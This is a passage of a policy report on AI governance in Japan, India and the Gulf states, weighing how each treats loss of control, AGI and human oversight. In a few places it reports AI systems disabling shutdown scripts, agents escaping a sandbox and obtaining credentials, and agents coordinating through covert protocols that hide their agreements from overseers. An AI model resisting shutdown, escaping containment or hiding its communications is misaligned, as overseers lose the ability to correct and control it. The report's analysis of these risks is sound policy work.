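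Technical difficulties also support the sceptics' case. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (AI Safety Governance Research Report, January 2026) describes defences for AI safety as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult. Officials can easily check whether a video carries a label, but laboratories are still working out how to check whether a model will obey a shutdown command in circumstances nobody has tried.

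The usual reply is that guidance often comes before regulation in China, so the absence of a duty today is weak evidence that there will be none next year. Labelling supports this view, as does how quickly the committee turned version 1.0 into a plan for standards. Officials could also have dropped the clause on uncontrollable AI after 2024 without attracting much notice, but they kept the subject and gave it more space in each edition.

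Given that record, China will probably adopt binding rules on some of the framework's risks, but the record is less useful for predicting which ones. The proposals that have become binding so far concern content and consumer products, where the regulator already had experience and the political leadership had a direct interest. None of the rules described above requires developers to show that a frontier model will stop when told to. A mandatory standard with a shutdown test would be the clearest sign that the loss-of-control principle had begun to affect how companies build their models.

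## Japan's AI Basic Plans: AI that creates AI, and open sovereignty

Japan's Cabinet approved the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026. The second plan states that AI can now create AI. The government presents this as technical progress and attaches no rule to it. The risks it discusses are mainly breakdowns, unclear responsibility and cyberattacks. It also wants "AI Sovereignty", but in a form that allows for foreign models.

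Both plans rest on the AI Act of 2025. Parliament passed it on 28 May and it took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), slides for the government's expert panel on AI. The act created a headquarters in which the prime minister and all the other ministers coordinate AI policy. Companies must cooperate with that policy, but officials can only investigate, guide and advise, and the act has no penalties. In December 2025, the headquarters adopted guidelines that rely on voluntary action.

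The Basic Plans bind ministries, not developers. Each specific measure ends with the names of the ministries that have to carry it out.

### "AI creating AI"

The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026, provisional English translation) states in its opening chapter that "'AI creating AI' has also become possible through the practical application of AI coding". It lists this after two other advances. Better reasoning has strengthened AI's "thinking ability", and models that handle images and sound as well as text have given it "eyes and ears". The government links all three to the spread of agentic AI, which it expects to affect Japan's economic, military and technological strength.

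*人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), the draft that the Cabinet Office presented just before adoption, uses similar wording in Japanese. It explains "AI creates AI" with "practical use of AI coding" in brackets. The verb for "create" (創る) also appears in "Create AI", the plan's slogan for building up Japan's own industry, so Japanese readers see the idea described as an achievement.

"AI that creates AI" can describe ordinary AI coding as well as recursive self-improvement. If a care home's coding assistant writes a chatbot to answer relatives' questions, AI has created AI, but the assistant itself has not improved. The passage mentions neither improvement nor repetition. China's Framework 3.0 explicitly named recursive self-improvement two months later.

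The plan mentions "AI creating AI" once, in a chapter that describes the state of the technology, and gives no ministry a task related to it. It doesn't require anyone to report or seek approval for research that AI performs, or provide for a public body to test a model before its developer uses it to work on the next one.

Some of the measures would speed up the creation of AI by AI. The government wants to support research by AI agents and describes AI-driven research as a foundation for all AI development. It does not distinguish an agent that looks for a new battery material from one that looks for a better way to train agents. The nearest thing to a safeguard is a remark that, as AI "learns, thinks, and creates", Japan must strengthen several capacities, including "control and management", which is listed after computing power, electricity, staff and data.

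### Terms the drafters did not use

Neither plan mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, according to a full-text search of the English translations and the Japanese drafts. The drafts include the December 2025 draft of *人工知能基本計画*, which the headquarters adopted unchanged. The Japanese search terms included 汎用人工知能 (AGI), 超知能 (superintelligence), 制御不能 (uncontrollable) and 暴走 (running out of control).

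Related words appear with other meanings. The word for "general" in AGI (汎用) occurs once in the second plan, in a footnote about staff who adapt AI to a particular workplace instead of supplying generic products. The measure on disinformation mentions "AI control functions", but the attached footnote covers only watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content.

"Frontier AI" in the English version of the second plan is also a translator's choice. The Japanese term is 高性能AI, "high-performance AI". The translation refers to "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors" where the Japanese means high-performance AI chips. The difference could matter in a law, because a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear but may stay above a fixed performance threshold for as long as anyone uses it.

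### Milk orders, liability and cyberattacks

The second plan groups the risks of agentic AI as technical, social and related to national security.

Its technical example is a large-scale failure caused by a chain of malfunctions. Suppose a supermarket's ordering agent misreads a public holiday and orders ten times the usual amount of milk. The dairy's agent treats this as real demand and cancels deliveries to other shops, and a haulier's agent reroutes its lorries to match. Each company can still switch off its own agent, so this is not loss of control, but nobody is watching the whole chain. Such chains may become common, and under the plan officials are to study an "AI economic sphere" in which agents trade with one another.

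The social risks include effects on jobs and uncertainty about who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the milk example, the supermarket, the dairy and the companies that supplied their agents could all blame one another for the loss. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the expert panel, said this uncertainty keeps Japanese companies from using agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026), the minutes of the panel's June meeting. The plan promises only to keep examining who should be liable.

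The security risk is an autonomous cyberattack, in which an agent finds a weakness in a system, then plans, carries out and revises the attack. This could describe an AI acting on its own initiative, but the measures that follow mostly address people who use AI maliciously. The Japanese plan does not separate the two cases, whereas China's Framework 3.0 has a separate clause on agents that break into systems while doing a legitimate job. The Japanese plan's main defence, using frontier AI to find and repair software flaws, would help in both cases.

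### Three responses and three positions for people

The government's approach, "responsible agile governance", combines institutional, technical and organisational responses. For example, a hospital might let an AI agent order medicines. The institutional response is for the government to keep revising laws and guidelines, such as those on who pays for a wrong order. The technical response is to build control functions into AI models and test them against a standard. One such function might stop the agent from ordering more than a set quantity. The organisational response is for the hospital to train its staff, follow incidents elsewhere and make clear who is responsible.

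The technical response comes closest to addressing human control, but it depends on standards that the plan does not set out. It also assumes that the controls will work. Framework 3.0 records cases in which models altered or disabled a shutdown script, a problem the Japanese plan does not mention.

A footnote in the second plan distinguishes three positions for people. At a town hall that uses an agent to process childcare applications, they might look like this:

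| Position | Definition in the plan | At the town hall |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | People take a direct part in carrying out the task | A clerk approves each decision |
| Human on the loop | People design and monitor the process, and AI carries it out | The agent decides, and a clerk watches the results |
| Human in the lead | People control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in decisions | Officials decide what the childcare scheme is for and how to use the agent |

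The footnote lists these as ideas under discussion, without specifying which should apply where. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC told the panel that each company currently works this out for itself. Another member, the information researcher Shinichi Yamaguchi, wanted guidelines for each field, because people accept AI for routine paperwork but often want a human to make decisions in court, in medicine or about promotions.

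"In the lead" sounds the most demanding and is the hardest to check. An inspector can count a clerk's approvals or read a monitoring log, but there is no similar record of who took the initiative. A company could believe that its managers were in the lead while AI agents made every individual decision. The plan's main text requires people to keep responsibility for decisions, but, as with the similar clause in Russia's ethics code, someone can be responsible for a decision without being able to reverse it.

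### New work for the AI Safety Institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 within a government agency for information technology. Japanese drafters can avoid the ambiguity of *anquan* when describing its work, because they have a word for safety (安全性) and a loanword for security (セキュリティ). The second plan uses both and gives AISI tasks in each area:

- It is to write guidelines for developing and using AI safely and securely, including agentic AI.
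- It will evaluate frontier AI "proactively", with the aim of deterring events that threaten national security. This includes assessing how good models are at cyberattacks and cyberdefence.
- It will collect and share information from abroad about AI vulnerabilities and incidents.
- It will help to draw up international standards.

AISI must also become able to assess guardrails and share information in a crisis. The government is to build a mechanism for using AISI's results in rules and in ministries' practice.

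The national security criterion makes some tests easier to justify than others. AISI would plainly test whether a model can break into a power company's network. It could also test whether a model obeys a shutdown command, but somebody would first have to argue that a runaway system might threaten the country.

The plan gives AISI no right to see a model before release and no power to delay its release. This is a serious limit because Japan relies heavily on foreign models, and an American developer could decline to take part. AISI is also limited by its staffing. In the Cabinet Office's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2025), the government promised to double AISI's staff immediately and used the British institute as its benchmark, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of £100 million. The second plan calls for more technical experts but doesn't give a number.

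### What makes the sovereignty "open"

"AI Sovereignty" in the second plan has two parts. Strategic autonomy means avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company. Strategic indispensability means that other countries need Japan, above all for semiconductors, data centres, communications, equipment and materials. The sovereignty is "open" because Japan intends to divide the work with like-minded countries and keep its systems compatible with theirs.

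The government's AI platform, GENAI, shows how the autonomy part could work. It serves about 180,000 officials, and the plan describes it as an embodiment of AI sovereignty because it does not depend too heavily on one supplier or model. If a supplier withdrew its model, officials could switch to another. For government, defence and critical infrastructure, the English text calls for "resilience against disruptions". The Japanese word (耐遮断性) is closer to "resistance to being cut off", which suggests that someone might cut off access deliberately. Putin expressed the same fear in November 2026 when he spoke of foreigners pressing a button.

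Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, described this arrangement to the expert panel as deterrence. If Japan can easily switch between models, a supplier gains little by cutting it off, so Japan need not make everything itself. The argument works best when the suppliers are in different countries. If every model on the platform were American, one order from Washington could remove them all. The government partly addresses this by supporting Japanese models and open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once a ministry has copied them to its own servers.

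A foreign government that followed Japan's own advice would try not to depend too much on Japanese chip materials. Japan's policy of making itself indispensable therefore succeeds only where its products are so good, or so hard to replace, that other countries accept the dependence.

Under Russia's law, whether a model is "sovereign" depends on who owns it, who trained it and where it runs. In the Japanese plan, sovereignty depends on whether the user can choose and replace models. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, has a section on this change titled "From 'Sovereign AI' to 'AI Sovereignty'". Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, justified the change to the panel on practical grounds, saying that Japan cannot realistically supply every layer of the technology alone and so has to decide which parts to secure at home and which to leave to partners.

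The ability to switch between models is meant to secure supply, but it also helps with human control. A ministry that discovers dangerous behaviour in one model can drop that model and keep working, but AISI has more models to test as a result.

### What changed in six months

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A new technology that can carry out business tasks | The centre of the plan, able to run whole operations |
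| AI that builds AI | Not mentioned | Already possible |
| Technical risks | Misjudgements, invented facts, inappropriate output | Large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions |
| Security risks | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks |
| Frontier models | No separate category | AISI evaluations, and use in cyberdefence |
| Dependence on others | "Autonomy and indispensability" | The same two aims under the name "AI Sovereignty" |
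| The AI Act | Investigations and guidelines under it | Continuous review of the act itself |

The aim of depending less on foreign suppliers predates the second plan. At the meeting that adopted the first plan, the communications minister warned against relying too much on foreign generative AI, according to the headquarters' minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要* (2025). The second plan gave the policy a name and added more detail. The account of risk changed more. In December the examples were mostly of a chatbot giving a bad answer or of people misusing AI, but by July they also included failures that spread from one system to another.

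New frontier models are part of the reason for this. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that officials had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they wrote the June draft's warnings about cyberattacks. The plan doesn't name any model. In May, the government warned its agencies and critical infrastructure operators to fix software flaws faster, and it published a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield.

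On 19 December 2025, the day the headquarters adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller version by the following summer, with investment targets and reforms, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). The models therefore did not prompt the second plan. Officials were already discussing a stronger AISI by February.

The government gave the public five days in June to comment on the draft and received about 9,000 responses. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had sent many of them.

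### Penalties for high-performance AI

As part of the review of the AI Act, the expert panel decided at its June meeting to set up a working group on AI rules. On 11 November a Cabinet Office group proposed safety duties, backed by orders and penalties, for companies whose AI exceeds a certain performance level, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports. On 27 November the government's strategy panel outlined a draft bill, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

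The working group's outline of 18 November reflects officials' main worry, which was that people could misuse high-performance AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism. It covers the providers of such AI. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) adds that the rules would also cover foreign companies, and that penalties would apply only to companies that defy a reporting duty or an order. A company would therefore not face a penalty just because its model caused an accident.

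One account of the bill does mention loss of control. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says the bill is meant to counter threats such as AI that departs from expectations and runs out of control. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. If both accounts are right, loss of control is a reason for the law but not one of the criteria for which models it covers. A model that was good at designing its successor but poor at hacking would then not be covered. That gap may be small in practice, since both tasks require skill with code.

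*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports a proposed maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000). The proposal also includes up to a year in prison for individuals and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. OpenAI or Google could easily pay such a fine. The inspections and orders would matter more to them, because they would give Japan its first legal means of forcing a frontier developer to make changes.

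Meanwhile, the government is loosening other rules. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that a council has begun work on removing regulations that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027. Japan will likely treat a few powerful models more strictly while removing obstacles for everyone who uses AI.

### Controllable AI and evolving robots in older texts

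Japanese officials were writing about control of AI long before the Basic Plans. In 2016 Takaichi, then communications minister, proposed principles for AI research to her G7 counterparts, including controllability. In July 2017 her ministry published draft guidelines for AI research and development, also for international discussion. The ministry asked developers to consider whether people could control their systems and whether monitoring, shutdown or disconnection from the network would work. It also asked them to test the systems in a laboratory or sandbox before release.

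This is more specific than anything about control in the second Basic Plan. The 2017 draft's definition of AI also included any software that changes its own outputs or programs by learning, so in principle the draft covered systems that modify themselves. However, it was voluntary, and it allowed "other trustworthy AI systems" as well as people to supervise AI. That is practical when a system acts too fast for a person to follow, but the draft leaves open who would supervise the supervising systems.

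The government's March 2019 principles for a human-centred AI society are about human dignity and people's place in society. They warn against depending too much on AI and against using it to manipulate people, and they leave decisions about its use to people. Both Basic Plans still cite them, but the second has officials reconsider what form they should take. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony suggested to the expert panel that it was time to move from "Human-Centric AI" to an "AI-Centric Society", because society was already reorganising around what AI can do.

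The Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research, adopted a more dramatic goal in January 2020. By 2050, Japan should have AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, evolve in intelligence and work alongside people. "Evolve" could mean ordinary learning or a step towards recursive self-improvement. One interim target for 2030 is that at least 90% of people feel comfortable with such robots under certain conditions, but meeting it would not show that people could stop the robots.

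### Why is there so little about AGI?

自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the Japanese overview of the ruling party's white paper, uses "AGI" when it introduces Shane Legg, the researcher it credits with making the term known. Legg told the party that the changes so far were only the beginning. The government's plan, three months later, uses the white paper's terms "AI transformation" and "AI Sovereignty" but not "AGI". Unfamiliarity with the term is therefore not a good explanation for the omission.

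One possible reason is that Japanese officials prefer to deal with harms they can already describe. The risks in the second plan are of this kind, and the bill's outline defines the models it covers by particular forms of misuse. A ministry can order an audit of a power company's software, but it is less clear what it should do about AGI. The 2017 guidelines are some evidence against this explanation, since they dealt with controllability in general terms before controlling AI was much of a practical problem. But they came from an expert conference and gave no ministry a task, so they could be more speculative.

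The other explanation is that Japan is trying to catch up in using AI. The slides on the AI Act give two reasons for the law: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many citizens are anxious about it. The second plan acknowledges that the gap with other growing countries in adoption and private investment widened up to 2025. Its English slogan is to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and the Japanese wording means the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. The Cabinet Office's July presentation, *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), says the working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about a fifth in 30 years. The government hopes to benefit from robots, self-driving vehicles and AI, which the presentation says could save labour equivalent to about 12 million workers.

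The need to catch up is a good explanation for why the plan does not make AGI a goal. The plan concentrates on robots and AI for particular industries, which can meet immediate needs. A care home that cannot find night staff, for example, needs a reliable monitoring system this year. The need to catch up is a weaker explanation for why the plan leaves AGI out of its risks, because a country that imports its most capable models could well fear them, and the government does fear them where cyberattacks are concerned. The preference for concrete harms explains that omission better.

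That preference has a drawback in the case of "AI creating AI". The government already regards it as real, so it is concrete enough for a ministry to handle. But it has not yet harmed anyone or caused an incident, and if officials wait until it does, the rule will come after the first serious failure.

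## India's governance guidelines: development first, evidence before restraint

An Indian government committee recommends judging AI risks by evidence of real harm, and Japanese officials similarly prefer to deal with harms they can already describe. The committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also advise against a separate AI law for now. Unlike Japan's Basic Plans, they name loss of control as a risk and propose measures against it. The IT ministry published the guidelines on 5 November 2025. They have no legal force, and in October 2026 the IT minister said that India needed an AI law after all.

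The ministry had published a first draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions on it. In July it appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to review them and write the final text. Ravindran and two other members had also worked on the draft.

India's emphasis on development predates the 2025 guidelines. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", concentrating on health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport. In 2021 it published two papers on responsible AI, which set out seven principles. The preface to the 2025 guidelines repeats the slogan, but the committee's reference list includes neither the strategy nor the papers. The committee adapted its own seven principles from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

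### A question about the next decade

The introduction mentions that some experts "speculate" that AI will outperform people in communication, scientific research and creative work within ten years, a forecast that comes from a 2024 survey of AI researchers. The committee asks what this means for AI governance if it is a real possibility.

The committee first answers in very general terms, comparing AI to nuclear energy, biotechnology and electricity, which can all do good or harm, and promising to balance progress against risk. But governments regulate these technologies very differently. They require a licence to build a nuclear reactor but let anyone sell an electric kettle that meets the standard. The committee does not discuss which of the two an AI that outperformed scientists would resemble, though its later advice to avoid licensing is closer to how governments regulate kettles.

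A passage on foresight warns that AI agents that can direct themselves and work together may force a rethink of current governance. The committee recommends research, policy planning and simulation exercises as India's AI industry matures. The action plan lists scenario planning and new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" as long-term items with no date, so this preparation could start after those risks and capabilities have appeared.

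A search of the full text, including the glossary and annexes, finds no mention of AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. The introduction describes AI systems that "continue to learn and improve", but this refers to ordinary learning. The term "general-purpose AI models" appears only in a table entry about Australia.

### Innovation over restraint

The third principle, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. Read strictly, the principle is a tie-breaker. Suppose a hospital can start using an AI tool for reading chest X-rays now or wait six months for more tests. If waiting would clearly prevent more harm than it caused, other things would not be equal, so the hospital could wait without violating the principle.

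In practice, the principle may have more effect than a tie-breaker should. The hospital can count the patients it treats sooner, but it has no figure for errors nobody has looked for yet, and people easily treat an unmeasured risk as zero.

The guidelines also advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing unless necessary, and to choose the least burdensome tool that works. A rule requiring frontier models to pass a safety test before release would be a mandatory approval, so a regulator would first have to show why India needed it.

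The central bank's report also recommended tolerance towards financial firms for first-time, one-off AI errors. The committee repeats this, adding that the rule of law is paramount and that enforcement should focus on preventing harm. Tolerance makes sense when a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate, because the bank can compensate the customer and fix the chatbot, but it makes less sense for loss of control, where the first error might be impossible to undo.

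Although "Do No Harm" is not one of the framework's seven principles, India's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, presented it as the core principle at the launch, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office.

### Control "as far as possible"

Under India's "People First" principle, humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". This wording is weaker than that of China's framework, which aims to keep AI "always under human control".

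The committee may have been admitting a technical limit. It notes that trading programs act too fast for a person to supervise directly, and suggests circuit breakers, automatic checks or built-in limits instead. But the same phrase could excuse a company that chose to make control impossible. To save money, for example, a port might leave out a manual mode from the AI agent that assigns all its cranes and berths. Human control would not be possible, and the port could still claim to follow the principle. A stricter text would bar the port from using the agent until it had a manual mode.

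Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer the government issued for its February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, rewords the principle so that humans should retain "meaningful control" over AI systems "wherever possible". Meaningful control might only mean having some real influence, whereas final control means having the last word. However, the new wording is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the explainer is a summary for the public.

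### Loss of control in the full text

The committee deals with loss of control in four places:

| Passage | What the committee describes | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | AI systems that coordinate through "covert protocols" and cause "disruptive loss of control" | Monitoring standards, audit trails, and a human in the loop at critical decision points |
| Risk list | Loss of control that could disrupt public order and safety | None in the list |
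| "Mitigating Loss of Control" | AI systems that evolve in ways people cannot fully predict | People able to review and override outputs; circuit breakers where AI acts too fast; monitoring, testing and reporting, especially in critical sectors |
| Recommendations | Loss-of-control risks, especially in critical infrastructure | "Require human oversight and other safeguards" |

The guidelines list six categories of risk, in this order: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and national security. A shorter list in the overview at the front of the guidelines omits only loss of control.

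The passage on covert protocols is the most original of the four. For example, an electricity distributor's buying agent and a power company's selling agent could settle on a shorthand that their engineers cannot read. If the distributor kept a human in the loop by having a manager approve every purchase, the manager would see the price and quantity but not what the agents had agreed about next month. An audit trail would help more if it recorded the agents' messages and somebody could decode them.

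Most of the measures suit a system that malfunctions but still responds to commands. For example, if a trading program starts selling wildly, the exchange can halt it and sort out the losses. The guidelines do not discuss a system that copies itself elsewhere or interferes with its own shutdown, although China's Framework 3.0 describes both. They also include nothing specific about controlling a model during training. They cite a RAND report on emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents but contain no emergency plan.

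The recommendation does not specify who should impose the requirement or by when, although "require" is a strong word and the government's explainer uses an even stronger one, "mandating". Neither the action plan nor the list of practical guidelines for industry has an item on human oversight, so a company could follow everything on that list without checking that it could stop its own AI.

### Why the committee advised against a new law

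The committee believed existing laws could deal with many AI risks, so India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". The government adopted this position. In December 2025, junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told the upper house of parliament that the guidelines do not set up independent audits or new oversight bodies under law (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

An annex pairs seven AI harms with the laws that already cover them. The harms include deepfakes, the use of personal data without consent, misleading advertisements and discrimination in hiring, but not loss of control. The list is only illustrative, though, and a company whose agent damaged a power grid might well break some existing law. The nearest binding duties are in cybersecurity rules, which require organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Those rules help investigators after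 an incident but do not require anyone to prove beforehand that an AI system will stop when told to.

The committee did look for gaps. For instance, it worried that people could misuse AI scan-reading tools to learn the sex of a foetus, and it wanted a review of the law against sex selection. The approach works best in cases like this, where the harm is specific, India has long experience of it, and a small amendment could address it.

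Deepfakes show how evidence can lead to a binding rule. The committee called them a growing menace that needed immediate action. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* explains that India's first binding duties specific to AI took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic AI-generated sound and images, and apply only to intermediaries such as online platforms.

### The governance group and the AI Safety Institute

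The committee proposed a small AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and study emerging risks. The government set up the body in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chairs it, and its members include the scientific adviser and the chief economic adviser. A minister can get other ministries to act more easily than an adviser can. But Vaishnaw's ministry also promotes AI, so he is responsible both for overseeing its risks and for how fast it is adopted.

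According to Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, the government has also created the expert committee that Ravindran and colleagues wanted as an adviser to the group. Under the original proposal, the committee's briefings would cover new AI capabilities, so it would be a natural place for officials to discuss AGI.

The AI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials, forecast the effects of AI and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It would also promote tools for detecting bias and explaining AI decisions. These can help check AI used in lending, but they would not show whether an agent could escape its operator's control. Like its Japanese counterpart, the institute would have no power under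 these proposals to demand access to a model or delay a release.

Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured, who wants an independent regulator "with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. His company sells AI testing, so it would probably benefit from such a regulator. He also says tests of foreign models should cover Indian languages, accents, castes and religions. A developer in California has little reason to check how its model treats surnames that reveal caste.

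### Sovereignty as access

In the foreword to the guidelines, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, describes the control of computing power, data and models by "a few global players" as a critical challenge. The government's response is to make all three cheaper and easier to get in India:

- **Computing power.** By August 2025 the IndiaAI Mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. It was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 more for "sovereign and strategic applications".
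- **Data.** A national platform, AIKosh, had 1,500 datasets in August 2025 and more than 9,500 by the following February, according to the government's explainer.
- **Models.** Four start-ups were receiving support to build sovereign models. The state covers up to 25% of their computing costs, 40% of it as grants and 60% in return for shares.

A farmer who speaks only Odia gets little from a chatbot that works well in English, and a foreign company may see no profit in improving it for Odia speakers. The committee therefore wants local datasets, culturally representative models and more use of public digital systems, including the translation service Bhashini.

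India's guidelines deal mainly with who can afford to build and use AI, whereas Russia's law deals with who owns a model and who trained it, and Japan's plan with whether users can switch to another. The Indian guidelines do not require chips to be Indian, and they allow foreign models. This kind of sovereignty can also support safety because, as the committee points out, developers need computing power and suitable data to test their safeguards.

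The government may take a stricter approach and ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). In December 2026, experts in New Delhi were still discussing how to define and measure AI sovereignty, according to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026).

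### A harm that gives no early warning

The committee wants India to assess AI risk in its own way, based on "empirical evidence of harm". A national database would collect reports of AI incidents, without penalties for those who report them. Officials would look for patterns, and some voluntary measures could later become compulsory.

This approach should work well for a hiring program that unfairly rejects women. The program repeats the same mistake, some applicants complain, and a regulator can act before most of the harm is done. A rule written before the complaints might have targeted the wrong fault.

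Loss of control could be different. Suppose that AI agents in India's power grid have a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster that people cannot stop, and that no smaller accidents come first. The chance of ten years without an incident is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the database would probably be empty after a decade despite the serious risk. The figures are invented, but the problem applies to any rare and severe harm. A clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low, and the first report may come too late.

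The guidelines leave some room for earlier action. Under them, regulators should give priority to "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", and a runaway system could count as such a threat. The guidelines also contain two definitions of an incident. The main text cites the OECD's, which requires a specific harm, while the glossary's includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. An agent that broke out of its test environment but did no damage would count only under the glossary's definition, which is better for an incident database meant to give warning.

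Such warnings already exist. Business Standard's September article describes AI agents that escaped a sandbox, coordinated through an outside message board and gained access to credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including communication between environments meant to be isolated. The committee had warned of unsupervised coordination between AI systems ten months earlier. A database limited to harm in India would have missed these incidents because they happened at foreign companies.

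Defenders of the evidence-first rule reply that a poorer country cannot regulate speculative risks. The committee itself mentions limited regulatory capacity and says many officials lack the technical background even to judge the AI they are buying. An inspector studying how an AI might hypothetically escape control has less time to check the hospital software already in use. Delay can also cause deaths by keeping a diagnostic tool out of a village with no doctor. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) add that India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern.

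Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, similarly argues in Business Standard that because India mostly uses models trained by others, a broad AI law would burden start-ups without reaching the laboratories that train the models. He would make rules binding for uses such as credit, hiring and public services. He would keep rules for models voluntary, but reconsider if an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or an AI system causes systemic harm in India.

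These are good arguments against a broad law based on distant fears, but weaker ones against a few narrow duties. Mangalwedhe's first trigger is a capability test, which officials can apply before anyone has suffered harm and which would affect very few companies. India could also require the operators of power grids and hospitals to prove that they can run without their AI agents. That would cost money, but the case for it does not depend on any forecast about AGI, since the same ability helps when a supplier goes bankrupt or a cable breaks. India need not produce all the evidence itself if its safety institute can use test results and incident reports from abroad.

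### A law after all?

The government began moving toward regulation before it had an incident database. In April 2026, Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that the new governance group would argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as calling safety the most important point, though the danger he described in detail was deepfakes.

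On 23 October he said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that warranted a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He also called for human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain why the government had changed its mind.

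By 6 December the paper had still not appeared. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports.

A new law would not contradict the guidelines, which ruled one out only "at this stage" and allowed for later laws on new capabilities as well as new risks. But the timing suggests the government is no longer waiting for evidence of harm in India. The best-known incidents of the preceding months happened at foreign laboratories, and the ministry's reason for the delay is about what new models can do.

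## The Gulf states: the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, like India, want access to computing power and advanced models, but they have more to offer in return. They offer foreign technology companies cheap energy, land and investment from large state funds in exchange for chips, models and expertise. Official texts from the Emirates mostly treat AI as an industry to attract. But one defines general AI, and Dubai's 2019 principles address systems that might autonomously hurt or deceive people.

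### The Emirates' strategy to 2031

The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* dates from 2018, the year after the country appointed a minister for AI. The Cabinet approved the strategy, according to Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10 year artificial intelligence strategy*, so it commits ministries more than companies. The UAE aims to become one of the leading nations in AI by 2031. The first of the strategy's eight objectives is to build a reputation as an "AI destination", and another is to provide the data and infrastructure to make the country a test bed for AI.

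The drafters estimated that output could rise by 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion). They assumed that every industry would automate as much as the technology of the time allowed, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They described the risk to jobs in more detail than any other risk. Automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administration, about 125,000 of them held by Emirati citizens.

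The strategy's English text does not mention AGI, recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The omission seems to reflect wariness of such subjects, since the strategy warns that AI policy discussions can "fall easily into abstract or implausible science fiction". To avoid this, it proposes basing policy on pilot projects. This is sensible for an AI that sorts baggage at Dubai Airport, because a trial on one carousel will show most of what can go wrong. A trial is less informative about dangers that appear only when systems become more capable.

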